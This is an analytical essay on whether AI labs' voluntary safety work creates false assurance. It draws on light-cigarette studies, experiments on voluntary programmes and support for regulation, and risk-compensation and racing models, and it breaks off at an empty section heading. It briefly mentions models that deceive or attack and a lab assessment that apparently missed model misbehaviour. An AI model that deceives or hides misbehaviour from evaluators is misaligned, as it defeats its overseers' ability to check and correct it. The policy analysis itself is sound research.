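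In *Smoker reactions to a "radio message" that Light cigarettes are as dangerous as regular cigarettes*, Kozlowski, Goldberg and colleagues avoided the problem of who chooses to switch by randomly assigning 293 smokers of lights to hear a correction by telephone and 275 to hear nothing. The message increased the desire to quit. When the researchers reached about half the participants again six to eight months later, 18% of those who had heard the message thought lights reduced health problems, compared with 31% of those who had not. Those who had heard it still wanted to quit more, but they were no more likely to intend to try within six months. The follow-up was too small to detect a modest change in actual quitting.

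This is far from what smokers had predicted about themselves. In the earlier survey by Kozlowski and colleagues, 32% of light smokers said they would be likely to quit if they learned the truth. An estimator who asks legislators or voters what they would do with better information, and uses their answers without adjustment, will probably get too large a deduction.

Taken together, the studies suggest that lights prevented between zero and 27 of every 1,000 switchers from quitting each year, and those that best control for confounding point towards the low end. Even a small effect could matter for public health. The National Cancer Institute put the number of American smokers at about 47 million in 2000. If 38% of them had switched and one-tenth of Tindle's difference was causal, lights would have prevented about 48,000 people a year from quitting. Because lights had almost no direct benefit,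 a small effect on quitting was enough to make them harmful on balance. The National Cancer Institute similarly said that lower-yield cigarettes were "a cruel deception" if they did not reduce risk and smokers switched to them instead of quitting.

Withdrawing a misleading claim does not always remove the belief it created. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to 'Low alcohol'*, a systematic review of that and similar labels, covers two studies of smokers before and after national bans on words such as "light". Fewer smokers held mistaken beliefs about these labels after the bans, but in one of the studies the beliefs later returned to their earlier level. Some people reassured by Anthropic's July account may likewise remain confident long after the September correction.

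### Where the comparison breaks down

Light cigarettes and AI safety work differ most in their direct benefit. Light cigarettes did roughly nothing for health, while a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons may greatly improve safety. A false belief that would make a useless product harmful might therefore only reduce the benefit of a useful one.

The protective actions also differ. Quitting smoking clearly improves health, whereas AI policy experts disagree about whether a given law would help. A smoker can reconsider every day, but a legislature may vote only once in several years. Millions of smokers make the same choice separately, so researchers can compare switchers with others, even if they dispute the regressions. A single vote in one legislature allows no such comparison, so any estimate for AI will depend far more on judgement.

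Hiscott mentions another limit. Tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on the harms of smoking, while some leaders of AI companies publicise the risks of their own products. Whatever these leaders' motives, a regulator who listens to them hears warnings as well as reassurance.

In the 1999 survey, the belief that light cigarettes were safer depended about as much on their feeling gentler on the throat and chest as on beliefs about tar. An AI system that is polite and rarely says anything shocking could reassure people in the same way, even if they have never heard of its maker's safety research.

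### Audiences that are harder to reassure

Specialists may be hard to mislead. They read the caveats in system cards, and months before Anthropic found its January break-in, METR's reviewers suspected that the company's assessment had missed misbehaviour. Some people who follow the labs closely now dismiss voluntary commitments altogether. If most of the people who could campaign effectively for stronger rules are specialists, false assurance among the general public may do less harm than surveys suggest.

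Some members of that informed group, however, think their own side has been fooled. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the existence of safety teams at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI had left the effective altruism and AI-risk communities "far too placated", and that they should try other things, such as pushing for a moratorium on developing general AI. This describes a possible channel for false assurance, because it is a claim about recruits and donors and names a protective action. Some behaviour fits the claim. According to a critic of Anthropic on the same forum, prominent people in the safety community advised engineers to apply to the company when it began, and wealthy allies invested. The critic adds that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours kept recommending Anthropic after it turned towards commercial products.

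Support of this kind doesn't show that anyone was falsely reassured, because a person can think a lab is dangerous and still conclude that the best place to reduce the danger is inside it. Some people also weren't reassured. The same critic wrote that many authors on LessWrong still supported safety work at Anthropic, but that people in side conversations raised concerns about premature releases. Knowledge may do less to protect people from false assurance if they have already committed themselves. Smokers of ultra-lights rated both lights and ultra-lights as safer than other smokers did. More trusting smokers may have chosen ultra-lights, or choosing them may have made smokers more trusting, and the same uncertainty applies to someone who has taken a job at a lab.

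Another participant in the forum discussion objected that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but can't say objectively that a lab is doing safety wrong. Whether the community is too placated therefore depends partly on whether a moratorium campaign had a chance. As an invented example, suppose 200 people joined labs instead of campaigning for a moratorium. If their campaigning would have raised the chance of a moratorium by a tenth of a percentage point, and a moratorium would have cut catastrophic risk by 500 basis points, they gave up an expected risk reduction of half a basis point. That loss would be deducted from whatever they achieved inside the labs.

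## Estimating the effect on demand for regulation

Campaigners, voters and officials can each make a binding AI law more or less likely, so the deduction depends partly on how much companies' voluntary safety work weakens their support for one. Researchers have studied this kind of effect with experiments, mostly about pollution. Typically they randomly assign some people to read about companies' voluntary efforts, give the others nothing or something neutral, and then ask everyone how strongly they support a proposed law. Participants don't choose their group, unlike the smokers who switched to light cigarettes, so the difference between the groups' average answers measures the effect of the reading.

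### Industry-wide programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran the experiments that most clearly support the false assurance argument. They proposed that firms can adopt modest rules for themselves to head off stricter rules from government. They tested this on members of the public, government officials and activists reached through the bird-conservation organisation Audubon. The experiments used strict proposed laws on six environmental issues. One would have banned all plastic packaging for food and drink, and another all neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees.

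The voluntary programmes differed in breadth and depth. Every company in the industry joined a broad programme, but only about half joined a narrow one. Companies promised large changes in a deep programme and small changes in a shallow one. The researchers compared each of the four combinations with no programme.

On a 100-point scale, a broad and deep programme cut activists' support for the law by 18 to 20 points, and a broad but shallow one cut it by 11 to 14. Broad programmes cut support by 10 to 11 points among the public and by 9 to 11 among officials. Narrow programmes had little effect on support in any group.

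A fall in support for regulation can be reasonable, since the law has less left to achieve if a whole industry actually makes large changes. The shallow programmes are more worrying because they promised little and still reduced support considerably. The public and the officials reacted about as strongly to small promises as to large ones, which fits Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that outsiders notice that a safety team exists but can't judge how good its work is. The activists distinguished between deep and shallow programmes, but their support also fell the most. This counts against the hope that well-informed campaigners are too sceptical to be swayed by voluntary action.

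In a follow-up, Malhotra and colleagues varied the share of firms taking part. Support for regulation fell by about 1 point when 55% of firms joined, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. The last 5% of firms therefore reduced support about as much as the first 75%, perhaps because a single company that stays out shows why a law is needed.

One lab's effect on support for regulation depends on how many others already have safety frameworks. Suppose there are six equally important AI companies and five have frameworks. Interpolation between the follow-up's figures implies that five frameworks would reduce support by about 6 points and six by 13, so the sixth company would be responsible for about 7 points. If only three had frameworks, a fourth would reduce support by another 2 or 3 points. A lab could also be responsible for more than its own share if others copied it, as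 Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind did with its policy. But universal adoption is unlikely, since it would require developers in several countries to join, including some that publish their models' weights. The White House commitments of 2023 were probably the closest thing to a broad programme, and the signatories' middling scores in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that the programme was fairly shallow in practice.

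Malhotra and colleagues also simulated different ways of dividing power among activists, the public and officials, and counted how many produced a majority for regulation. The share fell from 68% without a voluntary programme to 16% or 4% with one, depending on the programme. A shift of 10 or 20 points can have such a large effect only where support starts fairly close to the dividing line, since a law that 75% of people favour still has a clear majority after losing 10 points.

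### Smaller effects in later experiments

Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 people, designed to be representative of the American population. (ESG is investors' abbreviation for a company's environmental, social and governance record.) The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

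Their first experiment used Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste and bills that would make shops refund a deposit on bottles. Only some participants read about the pledges. The researchers also told some participants that Coca-Cola supported such a bill, told others that it opposed one, and told the rest nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because the company had taken different positions in different places. Reading about the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. It made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but it did not make the company's opinion of the bill more persuasive.

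One worry about Anthropic in particular is that its reputation for safety gives it more influence over which laws pass. The Coca-Cola result suggests that a better reputation doesn't necessarily give a company more influence over the public. But Kim and colleagues note that their experiments provide little evidence on whether a better reputation helps a company that lobbies regulators directly.

The second experiment was designed to make it easy for voluntary action to change people's minds. The researchers chose neonicotinoids because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also saw arguments against regulation, so that opposing it would feel acceptable. Support for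 regulation nevertheless rose, by about 3 points out of 100 in a comparison of separate groups and by about 5 in a comparison of the same people's answers before and after.

Participants' other answers suggest why the net effect was small. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. But those who read about Walmart also thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought that supported regulation more. These two tendencies roughly cancelled out. Someone who measured only the first would have found clear evidence of reassurance and might have deducted a lot for a loss of support that didn't occur.

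Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of an industry-wide programme. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, which was only marginally significant.

The repeat found a change of less than 2 points, far below the earlier 10 or 11. It asked the same people twice, and some may have kept to their first answer to seem consistent. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same method produced the larger change in the Walmart test. Many people may also have assumed by then that companies were making voluntary efforts, so reading about them added little. The researchers checked for this because ESG had been so prominent in the news. If so, the reassurance may be real but already in place, and no single company's announcement adds much to it.

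For the public, a fall of about 2 points is a reasonable central estimate for an industry-wide programme. The high case is a fall of 10 points, and a small rise is a real possibility. If the six-company calculation shrinks in the same proportion, the sixth company's share drops from about 7 points to about 1. This correction doesn't apply to activists or officials, because the replication sampled ordinary Americans. The larger figures for those two groups come from one set of experiments that later work has neither confirmed nor overturned.

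Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, measured people's opinion of companies separately from their support for a law. In late 2019 he surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about either disposable plastic in supermarkets or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, a second read about the companies' voluntary measures, and a third read the second group's text followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

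People who read only about the voluntary measures rated the companies' efforts as stronger but didn't think the measures were more effective. Their support for strict regulation fell by about 2 points on a 100-point scale for plastic and rose by about 2 points for cars, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. For plastic, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2, so a 10-point fall like the one Malhotra and colleagues found is unlikely in that setting.

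The accusation of greenwashing had a much larger effect on beliefs. It lowered the perceived effectiveness of the companies' measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, or about 11 points out of 100, but barely changed support for strict regulation or compulsory reporting. Similarly, the telephone message about light cigarettes changed smokers' beliefs more than their plans. Raising confidence in companies by 11 points may therefore reduce the demand for laws very little.

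But an average can hide opposite changes in different groups. When Kolcava divided his respondents, those on the political left and those who cared most about the environment became less supportive of government intervention after reading about voluntary measures. Those on the right became slightly more supportive, though not by a statistically significant amount. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main experiment, but they agree with Malhotra and colleagues' finding that activists moved most. If people who would have written to legislators lose interest while people who would never have written become slightly more supportive of regulation, the average can stay the same while the pressure on legislators falls.

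The companies' credibility also seems to matter. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) describes an experiment with 1,564 Swiss participants on whether the state should regulate Swiss companies' behaviour abroad. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Voluntary initiatives lowered that support, but only credible ones lowered it substantially.

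For AI, this suggests that a lab with detailed published tests would reduce support for regulation more than one with a vague pledge. But credible programmes are also more likely to work, so more of the reassurance they produce is justified, and they probably have a larger direct benefit to weigh against the lost support.

### When voluntary action raises support

Companies can also make a law more popular by showing that it is practical. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives the example of McDonald's deciding to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Its customers might become less willing to support a law banning the cages because they think companies are already dealing with the problem. Or they might become more willing because they take the company's decision as a sign that cages are a problem that needs a law.

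Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, concluded from two studies that announced changes to corporate practice can increase public support for legislation, although the effect depends on a person's politics. An earlier study that Kim and colleagues summarise found that support rose moderately after individual firms made commitments, particularly among conservatives. People who normally distrust regulation may be more comfortable with a rule that a successful company already follows.

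These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about a law requiring everyone to do what the company had just done. A company that has already changed its eggs has shown that the change is affordable and has less reason to oppose the law. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than anything the companies had offered. A modest programme gives no evidence that a complete ban is affordable, and it lets people feel that someone has found a reasonable compromise. The studies also differ in how many companies acted. When only one company changes, its competitors' behaviour remains an obvious reason to legislate.

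The table applies this to AI.

| What people learn | Proposed law | Effect on support | Comparable AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company has a modest programme | Much stricter than the programme | Malhotra and colleagues: down 10 to 11 points among the public. Kim and colleagues' repeat: down less than 2 | All leading labs have safety frameworks, and a legislature considers requiring a licence to train large models |
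| About half the companies have one | Much stricter than the programme | Malhotra and colleagues: little change | Some labs have frameworks and others don't |
| One large company acts | A ban or a labelling rule | Kim and colleagues: up 3 to 5 points | One lab publicises its safeguards while a legislature considers binding every lab |
| A company changes its practice | Requires the same practice | Dana and Nadler: can rise, depending on politics | A lab publishes system cards, and a bill would make them compulsory |

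The deduction should therefore vary by bill. A lab that publishes system cards probably makes a law requiring them easier to pass, and it also has a commercial reason to want one. Dana and Nadler mention a theory that some firms adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs. If safety work does reduce demand for regulation, it is more likely to reduce demand for laws that go beyond what the labs already do, such as a limit on training or a rule that lets a regulator block a release. If only those stricter laws would greatly reduce catastrophic risk, the same safety work could help the weaker bill and still do more harm than good.

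### Cases outside the survey

Besides voting on new laws, officials decide how closely to watch companies under existing ones. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency started the 33/50 programme, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Economists Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam, whose study Malhotra and colleagues cite, found that the agency then inspected participating companies less.

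This shows that voluntary action can change what regulators do, which no survey can show. Whether the change in inspections made anyone less safe depends on where the inspectors went. If they visited dirtier factories instead, the agency may have used its time better. If it just did fewer inspections, it lost a chance to catch problems among the participants. A government institute that tests AI models faces the same choice when one lab has published far more about its tests than another. Moving staff to the less open lab would be sensible if the institute can get access there.

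In the mid-1990s, German industry associations promised to reduce their carbon dioxide emissions, and the government shelved a planned energy tax. Germany introduced new energy taxes in 1999, after a change of government. If the pledge caused the delay, the loss was a few years of the tax, which should be weighed against whatever emissions the companies cut in the meantime. But a government that already disliked the tax might have dropped it anyway and used the pledge as an excuse.

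Comparing how many laws are passed in industries with and without voluntary programmes can mislead in either direction. Industries often make pledges because a law is likely, as the German companies appear to have done, and may then face more legislation than others even if the pledges delayed some of it. In other cases voluntary action fills a gap that government has already left. Roe (2025) describes the past decade's shareholder campaigns for corporate responsibility as a response to a deadlocked American government that failed to act even when voters wanted it to. An industry in that position will have few laws whatever its companies do, so it would be wrong to blame their programmes for the lack of laws.

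Anthropic has claimed to be in roughly this second position, saying in February 2026 that government action on AI had been slow. If a strict American law had almost no chance anyway, reassurance did little to stop it. But the lab is explaining its own conduct, and earlier reassurance could be part of the reason progress was slow.

### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have published a direct experiment for AI, in which only some respondents read about a lab's safety work before all of them rate a binding law. The closest test concerns a different risk. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model has subjective experience, meaning it can feel things. Some respondents learned that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences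 less likely, some learned that it had none, and the rest learned nothing about safeguards.

Telling members of the public that there were no safeguards had a large effect. In that group, 60% chose one of the two answers at one end of a scale from support to opposition, compared with 34% of people told nothing. Among people told that safeguards existed, the share was 30%, and the difference from 34% could easily be due to chance. Each group had about 250 people.

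People who heard nothing answered almost as if they had heard good news. They may have assumed that a large company would have some safeguards. If people make the same assumption about catastrophic risk, one more system card adds very little to their confidence, and the fifth premise of the false assurance argument fails for them. A lab would affect such people more by announcing that its safeguards were missing or inadequate. But the experiment was about machine suffering, on which few people have settled views, and the respondents imagined themselves as employees, not voters.

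Surveys of attitudes to AI regulation are more common, and at first sight they suggest that labs have reassured hardly anyone. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) uses answers that the survey company Dynata collected from 14,239 people in December 2025. The survey question was "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Average agreement was well above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who thought AI very risky were more supportive, and so were people who knew more about it. Support did not differ between people who trusted technology firms and people who didn't.

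That last result may not contradict the argument, even though trusting a company ought to make a law feel less necessary. The researchers estimated the effect of trust while holding several other things constant, including how risky each person thought AI was. But the false assurance argument says that safety work reduces demand for a law by making AI seem less risky. If trusting people want less regulation because they see less risk, comparing trusting and distrustful people who see the same risk would hide that effect. We would expect the strong link between perceived risk and support for regulation if the third premise were true, although people who already favour regulation may also be readier to call AI risky.

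A general question about trust can miss reassurance in other ways too. Someone may distrust technology firms as a group but believe a headline about one lab's tests, or take comfort from the idea that outside evaluators are checking. If the same news has reassured nearly everyone by a similar amount, comparing respondents won't reveal it. And a distrustful person might have been even more distrustful if labs had published no safety work. Low trust today shows that companies haven't reassured people completely, but it doesn't show how worried people would be without that work.

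The wording of the question also matters. It leaves open who should regulate, so someone who thinks the labs' own frameworks are adequate can agree that "AI requires regulation" without wanting any law. Lundgren and Tallberg tested preferences about who should regulate separately, by showing people pairs of invented proposals. Respondents chose proposals that put safety before innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that did the reverse, but they chose government regulation over self-regulation by technology firms only about 3 points more often. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. On average, the full sample rated even the less popular options above the midpoint.

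Other surveys disagree about what predicts support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) models answers to a nationally representative German survey from 2023 and finds that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they considered existing policy adequate. Lundgren and Tallberg found no effect of political ideology or trust in government, whereas *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both mild and strong AI rules. It adds that high trust in AI itself may reduce support for government intervention. Trust in AI could matter more than trust in companies, but where it comes from using a polite chatbot, a lab's safety work deserves little of the blame for the lost support.

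The environmental experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect than these surveys because participants were randomly assigned what to read, but two differences limit how far the results apply to AI. Shoppers can roughly picture what less plastic packaging would achieve, but few people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities works. The rest may go by whether a lab seems sincere, which could make reassurance stronger. On the other hand, the environmental texts contained promises and good news, whereas labs' publications also describe models that deceive or attack, and reading about those might make people want a law more.

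### From support to law

Even a large fall in public support matters only if the public's views influence whether a law passes. Kolcava cites research finding that citizens' preferences shape what governments put on their agendas, including on the environment. But getting a subject onto the agenda is much easier than passing a strict law about it. At the opposite extreme, Roe describes a deadlocked government that ignores its voters. The AI survey also suggests that public opinion has limited influence in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and leadership by the market, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

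Switzerland is a useful test of whether public support leads to regulation, because its citizens vote directly on some laws. *Neoliberal globalization, hegemonic crisis, and the struggle for a countermovement* (Laruffa and Martinelli, 2022) describes the campaign for an initiative to regulate multinational companies based in Switzerland. The Swiss researchers built their experiment on credible voluntary initiatives around the same vote. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported the initiative, but it failed because it also needed a majority of the cantons, the country's regions, and most of them voted against it.

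The vote was so close that a few points more or less in the right cantons could have decided it. The experiment suggests that credible voluntary action could move support by that much, but it doesn't show that it did so in this vote. Opponents ran a campaign, and support for an initiative in a survey can fall for many other reasons before polling day.

The effect of lost public support on a law's chances depends on how many percentage points the probability of passage falls for each point of support lost. In a legislature where a few opponents can block a bill, this rate might be close to zero. Suppose it is 0.2 for an ordinary bill. A 2-point fall in support would then make the bill 0.4 percentage points less likely to pass. In a close contest the rate might be 0.5, and the high estimate of a 10-point fall in support would make the bill 5 percentage points less likely to pass. Both rates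 are guesses, and the second result is more than twelve times the first. These figures are for an industry-wide programme, so a single lab is responsible for only part of the effect.

Support among officials needs its own rate, because officials write, block and enforce laws. A 10-point fall among them could matter more than the same fall among the public, although a legislator who likes a bill a little less may still vote for it. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey offers some evidence against assuming that influential people are easily satisfied with self-regulation. Respondents who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job preferred government authority over company authority more strongly than other respondents did, but cared less about putting safety before innovation. Few of them would have been legislators, however, and they were not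 asked what they had read about any lab's safety work.

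## Estimating the effect on developers' own risk-taking

Labs can offset part of the benefit of safety work by taking more risks, even if no legislator or voter loses interest in passing a law. A lab with a better safeguard may train a larger model, release it sooner or let it act with less supervision. Its rivals may do the same, since labs publish much of their safety research. Some of this risk compensation is a sensible response to a real improvement. Estimating the loss therefore requires knowing both how strongly developers respond to a change in risk and how much they overestimate that change.

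### A model of one developer

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer chooses an amount of activity, a, meaning how much it trains and releases. The activity brings it a benefit of a^(1−η)/(1−η), where η (eta) sets how quickly extra activity loses its value. If η = 2, doubling activity cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter. If η = 1, the benefit is instead the logarithm of a, and doubling activity halves the value of the next unit.

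Each unit of activity carries a risk k of a catastrophe that would cost the developer D, so a units of activity carry an expected private loss of D·k·a. The developer adds activity until the benefit of the next unit, a^(−η), equals its expected loss, Dk. This gives a = (Dk)^(−1/η), so total risk, k·a, varies as k^(1−1/η).

Suppose safety work halves k and the developer knows it.

| η | Activity | Total risk |
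|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rises 41% | Falls to 71% of its old level |
| 1 | Doubles | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | Quadruples | Doubles |

D covers only the developer's own loss, which may be a tiny part of what the world would lose. A developer with a low D takes too much risk at every level of safety, but it responds to a change in k in the same proportion as a developer with a high D.

Now suppose the developer is wrong about k, η = 2, and safety work cuts the true risk per unit by 10%. If activity stayed the same, total risk would fall by 10%. A developer who knows the true figure raises activity by about 5%, so total risk falls by only 5%. A developer who believes the work halved the risk per unit raises activity by 41%, and total risk rises by 27%. That is 37 percentage points higher than if activity had stayed the same, with 5 points due to rational compensation and 32 to false assurance.

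For small changes, this reduces to a rule. If the developer thinks the improvement is m times its true size, its extra risk-taking cancels a share m/η of the safety gain. Of this share, 1/η is rational compensation and (m−1)/η is false assurance. Safety work does net harm when m is larger than η. With η = 2 and a true cut of 10%, the gain disappears once the developer believes the cut was 19%.

The deduction includes only developers' mistakes about how much the safety work reduced risk. A developer who always thinks the risk is half its true level will be 41% more active than it should be, both before and after the safety work, so the work will change total risk by the same proportion as if the developer had been right. General optimism at a lab is dangerous, but it belongs in the deduction only if the safety work caused it.

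### When safety research raises risk

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a more worrying result from a slightly different model. In it, people outside a lab do an amount of safety work S, and the lab then chooses the capability C of the system it deploys, measured in units of the lab's own satisfaction. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or is safe. The lab values the catastrophe at zero and the safe outcome at C + v, where v is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work.

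The lab does best by choosing C = S − v, or zero if S is smaller than v. If v is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the lab uses all of it to deploy something more capable. If v is positive, which Trammell considers the more typical case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. A lab with very little safety work deploys nothing, so nobody dies. Trammell compares this to aircraft. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

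The result depends on the lab always having something more capable to deploy. Trammell also considers an upper limit on C, since at any given time there is a level of capability beyond which the lab would gain nothing from more. The table applies his formulas with v = 1 and a limit of 3.

| Safety work S | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
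| 4 | 3 (the limit) | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

Safety work is harmful until the lab reaches the limit and helpful afterwards. The one-developer model can describe the same pattern. When v is zero, Trammell's lab behaves exactly like a developer with η = 1, and a positive v acts like a lower η. A lab at its limit behaves as if η were extremely high, because nothing makes it do more.

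Trammell concludes that compensation can be more than complete when the lab prefers life without AI to the catastrophe and fear of the catastrophe keeps it deploying far less than it otherwise would. He still expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, because fear often doesn't hold deployment back that much, and because the risk is lower during the time people take to respond to a safety improvement.

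The second condition matters most for AI. A commenter under the post doubted that it held, since people did not seem to be holding back much, and noted that safety work is simply good if the world will go at full speed regardless. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance this would change once systems could offer enormous benefits along with large risks. By that reasoning, the share of safety work's benefit that labs offset by taking more risk should grow as models become more dangerous, and an estimate from a few years ago may be too low.

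In Trammell's model, a lab compensates more for safety work if it overrates how much each addition achieves, and less if it underrates this. He therefore recommends, all else equal, work that is more effective than people think, and work that improves the safety of the moderately capable system a lab was going to release anyway more than that of the stronger system it was holding back.

*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper whose subtitle asks whether safety work is "a climb to Armageddon", takes the argument further with the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Equipment that lets him get higher first only makes the fall worse. Like Remmelt Ellen's argument against working at the labs, this one assumes that failure is inevitable, so someone who thinks safety research might succeed has no reason to accept the conclusion.

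### Competition

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study what happens when several companies compete. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web tool, explains it with a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment moves the curve, so a company can make its system safer at the same performance or raise performance at the same level of safety. Each company will be tempted to raise performance because the company with the better system wins customers from the others, and this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit.

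The model also has a limit, called the performance boundary, beyond which better performance costs too much. Companies that care little about safety already operate there, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Fairly careful companies operate well below it, and for them a small improvement may encourage recklessness while a very large one still helps. If Anthropic is more cautious than its rivals, compensation should be strongest for its own releases, and the same technique may do more good if a careless competitor uses it.

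Modeling Cooperation regards an outright increase in total risk as highly unlikely in practice. Such an increase requires a safety improvement that works equally well at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule for who wins the competition. Trammell's basic model makes an assumption much like the first, since doubling S lets the lab double C at the same chance of survival. A monitoring method that works on today's models but fails on much stronger ones doesn't fit that assumption, unless the lab wrongly believes it will keep working.

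Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study when competing firms would stop scaling. They model two firms whose scaling risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm continues as long as the permanent percentage gain in its profits from another month of scaling exceeds that month's chance of disaster. If the gain is 3% and the chance of disaster is 2%, the firm continues until the gain falls to 2%. If safety work convinces it that the chance is only 1%, it continues until the gain falls to 1%. If the chance was 2% all along, false assurance explains all the scaling done as the gain falls from 2% to 1%.

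In this model, firms that can see when a rival stops will themselves stop at a definite point, though rivalry can push that point beyond where a monopolist would stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever. If they have little trust that the rival is rational, they always race forever, and disaster is certain. When firms race forever, a somewhat mistaken view of the hazard matters little, because fear of the hazard doesn't determine how far they go.

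Executives describe something close to this. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so". Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If the labs keep going because of competition, a little more confidence in their safeguards will not speed them up much, and η is high.

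An experiment supports the view that competition can cause risk-taking even without false beliefs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that participants' choices also depended on their opponent's last move. So a lab that uses a safeguard to pull ahead may lead its rivals to take more risks. But the participants were not running AI companies, and theory doesn't always predict the same behaviour. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state behind a moderately hostile rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

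Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model false beliefs directly. Their developers divide computing power between safety and performance, and one of them may think safety is easier to achieve than it is. The researchers asked which developer an outsider should help with cheaper computing power. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the developer who thinks safety is difficult is better for everyone's safety, provided the difference in beliefs is large. If that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals, the help can often make things worse. They found these patterns by solving the model numerically at many points and did not prove them in general. But people who back Anthropic because it is the careful lab are assuming that it is much more careful than its rivals, or that one of the model's other assumptions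 is wrong.

### Evidence from roads and clinics

Researchers have looked for risk compensation among drivers, cyclists and patients for about 50 years. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman evaluated American car safety standards introduced in 1968 and concluded that drivers had largely offset the benefit by driving more dangerously. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about medicine that protects people from HIV, says his results have since been proven wrong and argues that health researchers should move on from risk compensation.

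James Hedlund, a traffic safety researcher, proposed in 2000 that whether people compensate for a safety measure depends on four factors: whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and whether they are free to do so. Better brakes meet all four conditions for a driver in a hurry, while a stronger beam inside a car door meets almost none.

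Studies of helmets give mixed results, according to the literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* One study found no effect on cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harm. Cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often, though this may be due more to who chooses to wear one than to any effect of the helmet.

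Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, came closest to isolating false assurance. They fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told them only about the eye tracker. Those wearing the helmet scored higher on tests of risk-taking, although it could not protect them from anything in the tests. The researchers think the helmet unconsciously activated ideas of safety. This is a single laboratory study, and similar effects have often failed to replicate. If the effect is real, a safety team could make managers bolder about risks that the team does nothing to reduce.

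Trammell acknowledges that studies in many fields have found little or no compensation. He still thinks the effect is real, because drivers would obviously take more care if steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. He also warns that people can take years to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, so a study that ends early will miss the effect. The best evidence for strong compensation comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster can often win a race.

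In the one-developer model, η is above 1 if compensation is partial and perhaps 10 or more if there is very little. AI labs resemble racing drivers more than commuters on three of Hedlund's factors, because their managers know about the safeguards, the safeguards directly affect launch decisions, and being first is worth a great deal. On the fourth factor, labs are freer than racing drivers, who have officials to enforce the rules. These four factors are a reason to put η lower for labs than for ordinary motorists. The reason to put it higher is that labs have limited chips, money and staff, which they may already be using fully.

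### Signs from the labs

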